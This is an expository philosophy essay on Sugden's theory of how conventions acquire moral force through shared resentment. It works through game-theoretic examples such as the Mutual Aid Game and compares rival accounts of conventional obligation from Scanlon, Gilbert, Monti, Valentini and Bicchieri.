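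Some conventions have no moral force by this test. When the same two people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each can play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move, or can defect every time. In Grimalda's illustration, two tit-for-tat players get 10 each over the whole series and two constant defectors get 0. When one of each kind meet, the defector gets 3 and the tit-for-tat player gets −1. Both strategies are conventions in Sugden's sense, because if everybody else followed either one, you would do best to follow it too. A tit-for-tat player wants his partner to play tit-for-tat, since he then gets 10 rather than −1. But a constant defector also prefers a tit-for-tat partner, since he then gets 3 rather than 0. General defection could therefore last indefinitely without anybody resenting a neighbour who failed to defect. This fits the name Sugden gave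 his generalisation, the principle of co-operation.

### The Mutual Aid Game

Sugden (2005) points out in *Free Riders* that the only problem for two people in a prisoner's dilemma is to enforce an agreement that both would like to make. In a larger group, each person may also hope that the others will contribute even if he does not. Hume wrote about two farmers who need each other's help to bring in their harvests. Sugden's Mutual Aid Game extends this example to a group of workers.

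In some working-class communities in Britain before the welfare state, if a man was too sick or badly injured to work, his workmates held a voluntary collection for him. Sugden had this practice in mind for his game, in which one worker chosen at random is sick in each period and each of the others decides whether to contribute. After every period there is some chance that the game ends.

Under the workers' rule, everyone starts in good standing. If the sick worker is in good standing, all the others must contribute, and anyone who doesn't loses his own good standing. He regains it the next time he makes a required contribution. If the sick worker is in bad standing, nobody gives him anything, and nobody loses standing by refusing.

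This description lets us work out when a worker gains by contributing. Suppose there are *n* workers. A contribution costs the giver *c* and is worth *b* to the sick worker, and the game continues after each period with probability *p*. Let *D* be the advantage of starting a period in good standing rather than bad.

A worker has a 1/*n* chance of being the sick one. In good standing he then receives (*n* − 1)*b*, and in bad standing he receives nothing. He also remains in bad standing, since he had no opportunity to contribute, so he carries the disadvantage *D* into the next period if there is one. If he is healthy, he pays *c* and ends the period in good standing whichever way he started it. Hence

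*D* = [(*n* − 1)*b* + *pD*] / *n*, which gives *D* = (*n* − 1)*b* / (*n* − *p*).

If he skips a contribution, he saves *c* now and loses *D* if the game continues. He therefore does better to contribute when *pD* is greater than *c*, or in other words when

*p* > *nc* / [(*n* − 1)*b* + *c*].

If there are ten workers, and each gives up 1 to provide something worth 3 to the sick man, the threshold is 10/28, or about 0.36. The practice can therefore survive even if the workers think that each period is more likely than not to be the last. Contributing is a form of insurance in which a worker gives up 1 to keep his claim to 27 if he falls sick.

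Sugden concludes that the rule is a convention in Lewis's sense if the game is not too likely to end. It is also a convention in Hume's sense, because everyone does better with the practice than without it. Someone who ignores the collection harms a sick man who had good reason to expect a contribution, and other workers have been sick themselves or soon may be. If everyone can be expected to conform, the argument from resentment applies, and Sugden says conformity is a moral obligation in Hume's terms.

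### Members who can never contribute

Vanderschraaf used a version of this game to discuss his Vulnerability Objection to theories of justice as mutual advantage. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, explains that in Vanderschraaf's own theory of this kind, justice consists of the principles that rational, self-interested agents would choose to solve problems of partly conflicting interest. But some people cannot contribute anything to the common benefit. Vanderschraaf's examples include infants, old people with dementia, and people with severe disabilities from birth. If justice is a bargain for mutual gain, it is hard to see why anybody would include them. Vanderschraaf holds that a theory that gives them none of the benefits of justice is not a proper account of justice, and he thinks Hume's theory has this flaw.

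Other theorists have admitted the same difficulty. Sugden quotes David Gauthier, who derived morality from rational bargaining and accepted that animals, the unborn and people with congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

Suppose that *m* of the *n* members can never contribute but fall sick as often as the rest, and that the group always counts them as being in good standing. An able worker who falls sick now receives only (*n* − *m* − 1)*b*. Otherwise the calculation is the same as before, so it pays to contribute when

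*p* > *nc* / [(*n* − *m* − 1)*b* + *c*].

For a group of ten, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the results are:

| Members who can never contribute | A sick worker who is able to contribute receives | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 9 | 1.00 |

With two such members, the rule requires only slightly more confidence in the group's future than before. With six, the threshold rises to 1, which no group that might end can reach, because the four able members would each give, on average, exactly as much as they received.

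This supports Vanderschraaf's claim that rules of mutual advantage *can* protect vulnerable people. But the able members could instead set up a scheme that excluded them. If two of the ten were vulnerable, each able worker would average 1.2 per period under the inclusive rule and 1.4 under an exclusive one, and the exclusive rule would work whenever *p* exceeded about 0.42. If six were vulnerable, the four able workers could sustain an exclusive scheme at any *p* above 0.625. Self-interest can therefore support including a small number of vulnerable people, but it never requires including them.

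*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* therefore distinguishes two charges. The first is that a theory of this kind cannot protect the vulnerable, and the second is that whether it does so is only contingent. One worked example is enough to answer the first charge, but it can't answer the second because it stops working when *m* is too large.

Sugden doubts that the inclusive rule is even an example of mutual advantage. He imagines practices of mutual aid growing out of tacit agreements between pairs of self-interested people, such as Hume's two farmers. No such agreement would arise between a farmer who could help with the harvest and one who could not. The able workers all gain from having some scheme, but gain nothing from their relationship with members who never contribute.

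Sugden nevertheless thinks that people could easily come to include those who can't contribute. As Hume's remark about general rules suggests, workers who are used to the rule that everyone who is not sick should contribute could easily move to the rule that everyone who is not sick should contribute *if they can*. Sugden suggests that ordinary humanity could have the same effect, because the able workers have provided one another with vital insurance and it would be inhumane to deny it to people who, through no fault of their own, can't meet the conditions of entry.

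Once the group has adopted the inclusive rule, each worker does best to follow it if *p* is high enough, and general conformity makes it seem morally binding. Vanderschraaf seems to want a further assurance that the rule is a rule of *justice*, but Sugden, as a follower of Hume, is unsure what this would mean or why it would matter. For Hume, the obligations of humanity are no weaker than those of justice, and the two differ only in what causes the feelings behind them. People condemn a father who deliberately neglects his children as severely as they condemn a man who won't repay a debt. Sugden adds that the law in Hume's day required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants, and that Hume may have seen this as putting an existing obligation into law.

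As with property, the resentment argument needs some care here. If a healthy worker ignores the collection for a member who can never contribute, his able workmates lose nothing, and they save a contribution if he is the next to fall sick. Only the vulnerable member is worse off, so any moral force must come from her resentment and from other people's sympathy with it. It seems reasonable to expect that sympathy from people who have been sick themselves and relied on the same collection, but the able workers' own interests would not lead them to mind.

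Critics may find this reply too dependent on kindness. Eriksson (2024, *Filosofisk tidskrift*) describes a strong intuition that justice matters especially for such people, and that it is deeply unjust if someone must rely on others' changeable goodwill only because of a severe illness, injury or disability. She thinks none of the usual replies to the Vulnerability Objection succeeds.

Sugden can say that goodwill is needed only to bring the rule into existence. After that, even a worker who feels no kindness has a reason to contribute, because he wants to be in good standing himself. This is a good answer when two members in ten are vulnerable, but when six are, kindness, or at least an unwillingness to disappoint people, would have to sustain the practice as well as start it. And if the group has never adopted the inclusive rule, a vulnerable person has no well-grounded expectation of help,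 so on Sugden's account her neighbours have no cause to share her resentment. They would still have duties of humanity, but these don't come from any convention.

### Hume's creatures

Hume considered a more extreme case in the *Enquiries*. Suppose that a species of rational creatures lived among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought that the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them nothing in justice and they could have no property against our will. He was trying to show that justice originates only in public utility, and a rule restraining us for these creatures' sake would be of no use to us.

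The hawk–dove game gives the same result. If a man can always overpower one of these creatures without any loss to himself, he gets 2 by fighting, whether or not it resists, and at most 1 by yielding. So he has no reason to respect its possession of anything, and no convention of property between the two species can arise from self-interest.

By the effects of resentment, Hume meant retaliation. Sugden's argument relies instead on the feeling of resentment and on other people sharing it, so a creature that could not hurt anybody might still count as a victim in his account. But it must have had good grounds to expect better treatment. Creatures whose neighbours have always robbed them expect to be robbed again. They may be furious, but their experience gave them no reason to expect anything else.

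The Mutual Aid Game suggests that weakness alone need not exclude someone from a convention's protection. A member who can never contribute cannot punish a workmate who ignores a collection for her, but the other workers can punish him by withholding their contributions from him, and they lose nothing by doing so. Hume's human beings could adopt a similar rule, under which anyone who robbed one of the creatures would lose his claim to help from other people. Each person would then have an interest in respecting the creatures' possessions, and the creatures could come to rely on that respect. Self-interest alone would hardly lead people to adopt this rule, but it could help sustain the rule if they adopted it out of humanity.

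Hume knew that his example was uncomfortable. He remarked that the Europeans in America had been "tempted to imagine" that they stood in this relation to the native peoples, and so had thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. The remark implies that the settlers' conduct was unjust as well as cruel. Hume said no more about the case, so Sugden finds it hard to know how he would have supported this judgement. Hume could have replied that the settlers were wrong about the facts, because the native peoples were able to resist them, but few people will accept this as the whole explanation, since it makes the injustice depend on the victims' strength.

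### Rules that favour one group

Sugden's conditions do not require a rule to be fair, or even useful. Suppose a town holds its market on Mondays, although everyone would prefer Saturdays. No trader can gain by turning up alone on a Saturday. A baker who stays at home one Monday lets down customers who had counted on her, and they resent it as much as they would if the market were on the better day.

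Sugden separates a rule's moral force from social welfare, since his conditions for moral force do not involve comparing the rule with a better one. His account therefore allows for people moralising a rule that damages the public interest, which would be puzzling if moral approval came from sympathy with that interest, as Hume thought.

Rules that favour one group of people over another are a harder case, because the disadvantaged may not have the interest that Sugden's conditions require. Suppose that at the crossroads, drivers of red cars always have priority over drivers of blue cars. Whenever they meet, the red driver gets 3 and the blue driver gets 2. The blue driver is still far better off than he would be without any rule, when he would average 0.4. He also wants red drivers to take their priority, because if a red driver slows down instead, both wait and get 0. So a blue driver can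 be annoyed with a red driver who hesitates, and he may well believe that everyone ought to keep to the rule.

Suppose instead that the hawk–dove game has a colour rule under which red always fights and blue always yields when they meet. Red then gets 2 and blue gets 0. If half of each person's meetings are with his own colour, where no rule applies and the average payoff is 0.67, red averages 1.33 overall and blue 0.33. Without the colour rule, both would average 0.67. A blue player who fought back on his own would get −2 instead of 0, so he keeps yielding, but he would be delighted if a red player yielded to him.

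*Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination* (Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis, 2002) found that a rule of this kind can develop from an arbitrary difference between players. The experimenters randomly labelled half the participants red and half blue, then had them play a hawk–dove game. A convention that discriminated by colour evolved. When the experimenters gave the same players the additional option of cooperating, the disadvantaged players cooperated with one another most of the time, while the advantaged players did not. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis explain this with a modified version of Matthew Rabin's economic model of fairness, in which people return both kindness and ill will.

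The experiment shows that an arbitrary label can sustain an unequal convention. It is less informative about moral force, because disadvantaged players could have yielded simply to avoid the losses from a fight. Sugden's theory suggests that moral feeling would be divided by colour. A red player would resent a blue player who refused to yield, and other red players would sympathise. Blue players follow the same rule, so by Sugden's wording they are among the onlookers who could sympathise. But they have never expected a red player to yield, so they would probably feel little for a red player who was disappointed. The cooperation among the disadvantaged players fits this picture, though it has other possible explanations.

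Inequality does not always divide people like this. Imagine a woman who lives so far from the beach that she is the possessor in only one dispute out of ten. She averages 0.2 under the possession rule, but would average 0.67 with no rule. She would need to be the possessor at least a third of the time for the rule to leave her better off, so the mutual-advantage condition fails for her. But occasionally she gets a pile of wood and puts her two stones on it. If somebody then fights her for it, she gets −2 instead of 2 and feels as robbed as a richer villager would. She can sympathise with other owners because she has sometimes been one. So she may sincerely condemn theft, even though the rule against it leaves her worse off.

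People disadvantaged by an unequal practice are therefore most likely to share its morality if they sometimes benefit from others' conformity, and least likely if they always give way and would gain whenever a member of the favoured group broke the rule. Even the woman with the driftwood might change her mind if she compared the rule with a fairer one and decided that the other villagers had no right to expect her to accept it. Sugden's mechanism allows for such comparisons but does not depend on them.

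Grimalda uses slavery to argue that expectations cannot be the whole source of a convention's moral force. If they were, he writes, one might as well say that slaves conform because they would otherwise provoke their masters' resentment. The example counts against anyone who thinks that expectations alone explain obedience, since force explains a slave's obedience much better. It is less damaging to Sugden's account of moral belief, because a slave has no interest in his master's continuing to treat him as a slave, and so the others'-conformity condition fails for him. But each master relies on the others to return runaways, and a master who sheltered one would anger his neighbours, who might all believe that he had done wrong.

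Slaves could still give moral force to the parts of the practice that restrained their masters. If by custom nobody on an estate worked on Sundays, and the owner one Sunday ordered everyone into the fields, he would harm people who had good reason to expect a day of rest. They would resent it, and so would the slaves on the next estate.

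## Rival accounts of where the obligation comes from

Sugden explains why people come to believe they ought to keep to a convention. Most other philosophers who write about this ask whether the belief is true and, if so, what makes it true. A rival can therefore deny that the belief comes from frustrated expectations, or accept Sugden's explanation but say that expectations justify nothing. The narrow bridge, where the farther driver crosses first and makes the nearer one wait, is a good test for all these accounts.

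### An older duty applied to new facts

The simplest rival view is that conventions create no new obligations. Monti (2023) sets this view out in *Are There Any Conventional Obligations?* before rejecting it. Where everybody drives on the right, a driver who keeps left endangers other people's lives. He already had a duty not to do that, and the convention only changes what he must do to fulfil it. Similarly, drivers at the bridge already had a duty not to cause collisions or hold people up without good reason.

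Valković (2018), in *Normativity in Lewis' and Bicchieri's Accounts of Conventions and Norms*, questions whether we have any reason to conform to others' expectations apart from self-interest and morality. Suppose you are sharing a pie with someone who expects you to cut it equally. You might do so out of self-interest, because you don't want her to throw the smaller piece in your face or because you want her to think well of you. You might also do so for a moral reason, because you don't want her to go hungry or feel slighted. Valković argues that if we set both kinds of reason aside, it is unclear what "a reason to fulfil her expectation" would mean. Reasons to fulfil others' expectations are also only presumptive. In a corrupt country, an official may expect and want a bribe, but a conviction that bribery is wrong can easily outweigh his preference.

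Lewis's account seems right about reasons, but it doesn't explain why the pushy driver is in the wrong. One driver has to wait at the bridge, and either would lose about half a minute by waiting. A general duty to satisfy other people's preferences would require each to let the other go first. The nearer driver has a better claim only because he reasonably expected to go first. Lewis allowed for this by giving reasonable expectations a special place in his presumption, but he didn't explain why they matter.

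T. M. Scanlon, an American moral philosopher, describes a duty that concerns expectations. In one of his examples, a man's spear has landed across a river, near a stranger whose boomerang has landed on the man's side. The man leads the stranger to believe that he will return the boomerang if the stranger throws back the spear. The stranger throws it back, but the man walks off without returning the boomerang. He has made no promise and the two share no conventions, but he has plainly wronged the stranger. *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a set of course notes from Pomona College, presents cases like this as a challenge to Hume, who thought that promises could not bind anyone without a convention.

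Scanlon's principle of loss prevention covers such cases. If you have intentionally or negligently led someone to expect that you will do something, and you have reason to believe that she will suffer a significant loss if you don't, the principle requires you to take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. You can warn her in time, do what she expects, or compensate her.

*Scanlon on Promising* argues that every attempt to reduce the wrong of breaking a promise to the wrong of disappointing an expectation ends in a logical impasse. In a familiar form of this worry, you can rely on my promise only if you think it binds me, but on Scanlon's view it binds me only because you rely on it. Conventions avoid this circle. The nearer driver expects to go first because farther drivers have given way on hundreds of earlier occasions, and he can expect this without any opinion about their duties.

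But other drivers gave him this expectation, and the one now approaching may never have met him. In an early version of a paper on tacit agreement, Andrighetto, Tummolini and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Alice, who expects Bob to do something because John, whom she trusts, told her Bob would. Her expectation is reasonable, but Bob had no part in producing it, so it is hard to see why he should have to fulfil it.

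### Silence as agreement

The final version of *A convention or (tacit) agreement betwixt us* (Tummolini, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2013) traces the obligation to the principle of Reliability. If you intentionally induce somebody to rely on the truth of something, or "actively allow" her to, she has a right to be warned if it turns out to be false. If it concerns your own future conduct and it is too late for a warning, she has a right that you either make it true or compensate her.

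You actively allow somebody to rely on you if you confirm her belief, but not if you merely fail to correct it. On this account, silence can amount to confirmation. Suppose that Bob never drives on Mondays, because he hates the traffic, and that Alice therefore plans to take his car to a meeting next Monday. Each of them knows this and knows that the other does. Bob says nothing about it all week, and on Monday morning he takes the car. Alice will probably resent it, but Sugden's theory of moral belief does not settle whether she is *entitled* to.

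Alice believes that Bob won't take the car. His silence is evidence for this belief if he is more likely to be silent when it is true than when it is false. As an illustration, suppose she is 80 per cent confident, which is odds of 4 to 1. If she thinks he would keep silent nine times in ten when he didn't need the car but only three times in ten when he did, his silence triples the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92 per cent. If he would be equally likely to keep silent in either case, she learns nothing. The paper adds that people tend to interpret ambiguous evidence as support for what they already believe, so Alice will probably take his silence as confirmation even if she can't estimate these chances. Bob has the same tendency and can foresee this.

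The argument assumes that people in such situations naturally understand silence as confirming one another's expectations, and that they share a value of not acting from hostility. Without this value, Alice might reasonably suspect that Bob was keeping quiet to harm her. The value also supports the principle itself, since someone who ignores losses that he has encouraged another person to risk is treating her as an enemy would. Tummolini and colleagues conclude that even a convention that did not begin with an agreement gives rise to tacit agreements.

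At the bridge, the farther driver sees the other car approaching at full speed and knows that its driver expects him to stop. On this account, if he gives no sign that he will do otherwise, he confirms that expectation and must stop. But he has only a few seconds to give a sign, and a driver who intended to push in would be just as silent. The argument is much more persuasive for people who live together than for strangers in cars. It also seems to demand too much. Andrighetto and colleagues hold that Bob would wrong Alice even if he left her the car but showed afterwards that he minded, yet a driver who gives way with a scowl has surely done everything the first-on rule requires.

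Monti objects to any account that bases obligation on reliance. Suppose the farther driver flashes his lights from a long way off to show that he won't stop. The nearer driver no longer expects him to stop, and has time to slow down gently. Scanlon's principle requires only a timely warning, but most people would say that the farther driver still has to give way. Monti thinks that most conventions bind even a person who announces that she will break them.

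This is also a difficulty for Sugden. Regular users of the bridge may all know one driver who never gives way. He disappoints nobody's expectations, yet they probably resent him more than anyone else. Hume's remark about general rules gives Sugden a plausible explanation of their resentment. It would not show that the driver has a duty, because the fact that a feeling has spread beyond its original cause does not justify it.

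Monti also compares conventions with mere habits. If an older duty and some new facts were enough to make a convention binding, a habit with the same effects would bind people too. Suppose the residents of a block of flats never hold parties on weekday evenings, because they are tired. One evening somebody holds one, and a neighbour who was counting on an early night lies awake. This meets Sugden's conditions for resentment. But by Monti's standard the party breaks no conventional obligation, because the residents have never held one another to the habit. Many people in the neighbour's position would be annoyed but unsure whether they had a right to complain. Their uncertainty suggests that expectation and harm may not be quite enough, although Monti does not consider the comparison conclusive.

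### Respect for other people's commitments

An atheist may dress modestly in a church, and a communist may keep off private land, even if each thinks the rule unjustified and isn't worried about disappointing anyone. In *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms* (2023), Laura Valentini tries to explain why such people ought to comply. According to Nieswandt's *Must I Honor Your Convictions?* (2024), Valentini derives the duty to follow a social norm from a general duty to respect other people's commitments. The same respect would lead you to walk around somebody's sandcastle rather than through it. The commitments must be authentic and morally permissible, and respecting them must not be too burdensome. Weightier considerations can override the duty.

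This account deals well with the driver who flashes his lights. The other drivers remain committed to the first-on rule whatever he announces, and he would have to wait only half a minute. It also covers a visitor who knows the rule but thinks it silly. Valentini says that an outsider usually has a reason to respect a local convention, a claim Sugden does not make.

Nieswandt doubts that the general duty exists. She imagines a neighbour who parades down the street every morning wearing nothing but the national flag, and who has leafleted every house asking passers-by to stand to attention. His commitment is authentic and harmless, and satisfying him would take only a moment. Nieswandt thinks she has no duty to do it. Her only reason to, if she had one, would be to make him happy. And if commitments bind other people, she can't see why it should matter whether they belong to a convention.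 Yet a driver who is privately and passionately convinced that red cars should go first does not thereby acquire a right to cross first in his.

Valentini could say that a person who flouts a social norm disregards many people's commitments at once. That might explain why the duty is stronger where there is a convention, but a single person's commitment would still create a weak duty. Nieswandt finds even that implausible, because she thinks other people's states of mind, whether commitments or expectations, cannot create duties by themselves. Her objection counts against Scanlon too.

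Nieswandt also complains that Valentini's conditions give little guidance. For example, a baker need not let a racist apprentice refuse to serve customers from ethnic minorities, because racist commitments are impermissible. Nieswandt agrees with this conclusion but says it follows from the equality of persons, not from respect for agency. If the apprentice instead refuses to serve anyone carrying a plastic bag, her commitment is probably permissible, and whether the baker must accommodate her seems to depend on how one measures the burden on the baker. Likewise, standing for a national anthem takes little effort, but a pacifist may feel that it is a great burden.

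Valentini sees it as an advantage that people with different moral theories can accept her principle and still disagree about which norms bind. This is a fair answer about permissibility, since she can explain how an acceptable norm binds people without saying which norms are acceptable. It helps less with the question of how much people must give up to comply, where her only firm limit is that nobody has to sacrifice their own agency for the sake of other people's. Neither problem is serious in the bridge case.

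Nieswandt's own account posits no underlying duty. If you ask why you can't take a certain bicycle, "It's hers" is normally a complete answer, even though her owning it consists only of duties like this one. Whether to have private property at all is a different question, which people answer by considering the purpose of the practice. In the same way, the driver who had to brake can say, "I was nearer." He probably would say this, but it only restates the rule, and Hume wanted to know why people treat such rules as binding.

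### Joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert thinks that a convention belongs to a group rather than to its members individually. In one of her examples, some colleagues have had tea together at four every day for months, and then one of them goes home early without saying anything. The others may feel that she owes them an explanation. On Gilbert's account, this is because the colleagues have jointly committed themselves to a principle, roughly that they have tea at four. No member can cancel a joint commitment alone, as she could a personal decision, so each owes conformity to the others and has the standing to rebuke a member who stays away.

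Gilbert's account shows why the others can demand an explanation from her and not merely regret her absence. Under it, she also could not have released herself by announcing in the morning that she would not come. Gilbert does not regard the obligation as moral, so it doesn't depend on whether anybody suffers or whether the principle is good.

In *On convention*, the legal philosopher Andrei Marmor (1996) argues that joint acceptance fails to distinguish conventions from many other rules that people follow. The tea drinkers might also jointly accept a rule against stealing from one another, for example, though no other rule would have served equally well. Marmor also says that joint acceptance does not give anyone a reason to act. Lewis's theory does, although he thinks it applies only to conventions that solve coordination problems, and not to those that create a practice with values of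 its own.

Gilbert can reply that a commitment is itself a reason. If you have decided to go swimming on Saturday, your decision counts in favour of going until you change your mind, and in a joint commitment you can't change your mind alone. That is a reasonable answer for colleagues who see one another every day, but it is harder to believe that drivers who have never spoken have committed themselves to anything together. They often raise a hand to thank one another, which could be an open sign that they accept a common rule, but people who merely found the rule useful would do the same. A visitor who has never used the bridge before is not a party to any such commitment, yet the regular drivers would resent him for pushing in. Whether people treat shared practices as joint commitments is partly an empirical question, which Guala has tested in the laboratory.

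### Holding one another to account

Monti traces the obligation to the demands people make of one another. He says you have an obligation to do something if it is appropriate for someone else to demand it of you, and to blame you if you fail without an excuse. He also uses "convention" more narrowly than Lewis did. For Monti, a convention exists when most people follow a practice, hold one another to it, and believe they are accountable partly because they do so. He calls his theory second-personal, after Stephen Darwall's term for reasons that arise from one person's accountability to another.

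Much of Monti's paper argues against other theories. Besides the principle of loss prevention, Scanlon has a principle about established practices, which says that when an activity needs some rule and several would do, it is wrong to violate the one people generally accept. This fits the bridge example very well. But Monti points out that the need for a rule is a reason to establish one and not to undermine it, and a single breach seldom undermines a rule. Scanlon might mean that it would be valuable for drivers to be accountable to some rule. According to Monti, that is a reason to make them accountable and does not show that they already are. He raises the same objection against David Owens, who thinks people have an interest in having obligations for their own sake.

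H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls developed a principle of fairness under which those who benefit from other people's restraint owe them similar restraint in return. Monti imagines a neighbourhood where everybody is supposed to help clean the park on the first Sunday of the month. A well-known artist enjoys the park every day but prefers to play football on Sundays, so he repays his neighbours by decorating the streets. They value this more than they would have valued his help in the park, but some of them still blame him for staying away. If they are right to blame him, it can't be because he gave nothing back. Likewise, a driver could not earn the right to push in by repainting the bridge.

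Marmor thinks that people who have a reason to take part in a practice such as football thereby have a reason to follow its rules. Monti replies that a footballer must not handle the ball even if she had no obligation to play. A player who commits a foul is still playing, so following every rule can't be a condition of taking part.

Monti's example is a building whose residents do not allow parties after 8 p.m. His neighbour Ann keeps him awake with a party, and at eleven he goes downstairs and tells her to end it. Later he plans a late party himself, and Ann demands that he not hold it. By telling Ann to end her party, he implied that she was accountable to him. Since neither has higher standing, he was also treating himself as accountable to her. He can't reject her demand now without undermining the one he made. Monti infers that her demand is not inappropriate, that it is therefore appropriate,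 and that he has an obligation not to hold the party.

A practice of making demands on one another creates an obligation only if people justify those demands, at least partly, by appealing to the practice. If someone stops Ann from beating her dog because the dog is suffering, he doesn't create a rule against cruelty that binds them both. If his reason is a good one, the duty already existed. People's accountability to each other must also have some value. Otherwise, returning runaway slaves would be obligatory in any society whose members all demanded it of one another. When a practice has no value, everyone should give up their demands.

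Sugden's theory implies that masters might sincerely believe they ought to return one another's runaways. Monti's implies that they would be mistaken, which is compatible with their sincerely believing it.

Most regular drivers at the bridge have sounded their horns at somebody who pushed in, and have thereby accepted that others may do the same to them. Holding one another to the first-on rule is useful to them because the rule prevents collisions. The farther driver must therefore give way even if he has flashed his lights and nobody is relying on him. A new driver may never have reproached anybody, but Monti is inclined to count a public readiness to do so as enough. He accepts that very young children cannot have conventional obligations, because they can't hold other people to account, though they can have conventional rights.

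The inference from "you can't complain" to "the demand is appropriate" is open to doubt. If two neighbours have each made a groundless demand on the other, neither is in a good position to object, but they might do better to withdraw both demands than to obey them. Monti would say they should withdraw them only if the practice has no value. His argument then depends heavily on the value of accountability, which he had criticised Scanlon and Owens for relying on.

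He answers that the demands and the value together create the obligation. Suppose it would be valuable for the residents to be accountable for keeping flowers on their balconies. As long as nobody has asked anyone to do so, Ann can't simply insist that a neighbour put some out. Once the residents have been reproaching one another about their balconies for a year, the neighbour can hardly object when she mentions his dead geraniums. The example makes the combination plausible but doesn't fully repair the inference.

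How such a practice could start is also puzzling, because the first demands are for something that nobody yet owes. Monti regards these demands as invitations to build a valuable practice, and they may be worth making even though they are not yet appropriate. Sugden's account of this stage is more convincing. The first driver to use his horn at the bridge was angry because he had just had to brake, and he was hardly inviting anyone to build a practice. The two theories fit together fairly well, since resentment could explain why people begin to make demands, and Monti's argument might explain how some demands come to be justified.

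### Expectations that people regard as legitimate

Bicchieri, like Sugden, is mainly interested in what people believe and do. In her theory, a convention requires only empirical expectations, while a social norm also requires normative ones. According to Valković's account of her conditions for a social norm, enough people must know the rule and prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to, perhaps with the threat of a sanction. Unlike conventions, social norms apply where people's interests partly conflict. For example, you would like to use your neighbours' belongings without asking, but you would rather they didn't do the same with yours. In Bicchieri's view, some people follow such a norm because they fear punishment, and others because they regard the expectations as legitimate.

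On Bicchieri's account, conventions can become social norms when a breach harms other people. This fits the bridge example, and Valković quotes Bicchieri's example of a reckless driver whom everybody blames. Conventions can also become norms when breaches harm nobody, if people grow so used to the conventions that they come to value them. Her examples are table manners and foot-binding in China. Bicchieri adds to Sugden's conditions on an expectation that the person who is to fulfil it must think it legitimate, unless a sanction would persuade him to comply.

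The case of the corrupt official shows why this might matter. Nearly everyone has paid him, so he has very good reason to expect a bribe, and he may be furious with a visitor who offers nothing. But few other people will think the visitor ought to have paid. Sugden can explain this too, because people who have had to pay bribes are unlikely to sympathise with the official, though other officials might take his side.

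Valković objects to the idea of legitimacy. If an expectation is legitimate because other people ought to fulfil it, the theory has assumed the obligation. If it is legitimate because disappointing it would hurt somebody, the obligation rests on an ordinary moral principle. Bicchieri can reply that she is describing what people feel. She writes that apart from long habit there is "no deeper foundation" to the rights and obligations they perceive. Sugden explains the same perception more specifically, saying that people think an expectation legitimate when they would share the anger of someone let down by another person.

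Valković also doubts that preferring that a convention exist differs from preferring that everyone follow it. The two preferences may be the same in Lewis's coordination problems, but they differ for the woman who lives far from the beach. She wants others to respect her driftwood, even though the rule that protects it leaves her worse off.

### Rules without regularities

In *Norms and Conventions*, Southwood and Eriksson (2011) argue that norms and conventions often occur together but that neither ever guarantees the other. They define a norm as a rule that people in some group generally accept. Accepting a rule means thinking that one must follow it and being disposed to criticise those who don't.

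Southwood and Eriksson describe some friends who have lunch at Imelda's Inn every Friday at noon. Each goes because he expects the others to be there and wants to see them, and another inn would have done as well. This satisfies Lewis's conditions for a convention. But the friends had moralistic parents and detest obligations, so they enjoy the lunches only because nobody has to come. If they began to think they ought to attend, they would stop going. Southwood and Eriksson conclude that Lewis was wrong to think that every convention is also a norm.

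The lunches also seem to meet Sugden's conditions, since attendance is regular and each friend expects and wants the others to come. However, his claim is about how people usually react, so one unusual group does not refute it. The friends have also deliberately removed the ground for resentment by making clear that anyone may stay away, which nobody at the bridge has done. Still, the example shows that people's understanding of a practice can prevent the "ought" from developing even where expectations are strong.

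Norms can also exist without conventions. Southwood and Eriksson imagine that Moldovans generally condemn urinating in public swimming pools and believe that people refrain from it, yet often do it themselves. They have a norm against it but no regularity of refraining. This is a smaller problem for Sugden than it appears, because the belief that others conform is enough for resentment, at least while the deception lasts. A swimmer who discovers what his neighbour has been doing will be disgusted partly because he expected otherwise.

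Their example of nudity on Australian beaches is more difficult. Suppose every Australian secretly wants everyone to go naked on the beach, but still thinks it wrong and disapproves of anyone who does it. Someone who undresses harms nobody and does what the others secretly want. The others'-conformity condition fails, so Sugden's argument cannot explain their disapproval. This does not contradict him, because his conditions are meant to be sufficient for a practice to acquire moral force, but it shows that some norms must have another source.

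Southwood and Eriksson think norms and conventions differ in purpose. Conventions help people coordinate, while norms make them accountable to one another. The first-on rule does both, since a driver can use it to predict what the other car will do and to complain when the prediction fails. Unlike Monti, they do not claim that the complaint is ever justified, only that people who accept the rule will think it is.

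The accounts differ most clearly over whether expectation is enough and whether an unfair convention can bind:

| Account | What creates the obligation | Is a well-grounded expectation enough? | Can an unfair convention bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sugden's argument** | Shared resentment of harmful breaches | No, a breach must also harm somebody | People may believe that it does |
| **Older duties** | Self-interest and independent moral principles | It adds to a presumptive reason | Only until a weightier reason outweighs it |
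| **Reliance and tacit agreement** | Having caused or confirmed somebody's reliance | No, one must share responsibility for it | Perhaps, if people rely on it and no weightier duty applies |
| **Agency respect** | Other people's authentic commitments | No | Not if the commitments are impermissible |
| **Joint commitment** | The group's commitment to a principle | No | Yes, though not morally |
| **Second-personal account** | Mutual demands, if accountability has value | No | Only if the accountability still has value |
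| **Social norms** | Expectations that people regard as legitimate | No | People may feel that it does |
| **Accepted rules** | General acceptance of a rule | No | People may accept that it does |

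## Does resentment already presuppose a moral standard?

Sugden explains the belief that one ought to give way at the bridge by the resentment of drivers who had to brake. If their resentment includes the thought "he wronged me", Sugden has assumed the kind of belief he set out to explain. If they are only angry at having to brake when they expected a clear road, the explanation isn't circular, but it is unclear why their anger should lead anyone to think that the other driver *ought* to have waited. People get angry at jammed vending machines without concluding that the machines have failed in a duty.

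According to *Resentment and Morality*, a doctoral dissertation in philosophy, philosophers often reason in a circle. They assume that resentment is anger plus the belief that one has been morally wronged, and then use resentment to explain what moral wrongness is. Some of them think the circle is harmless, but the dissertation argues that such accounts are too uninformative to help us understand moral concepts.

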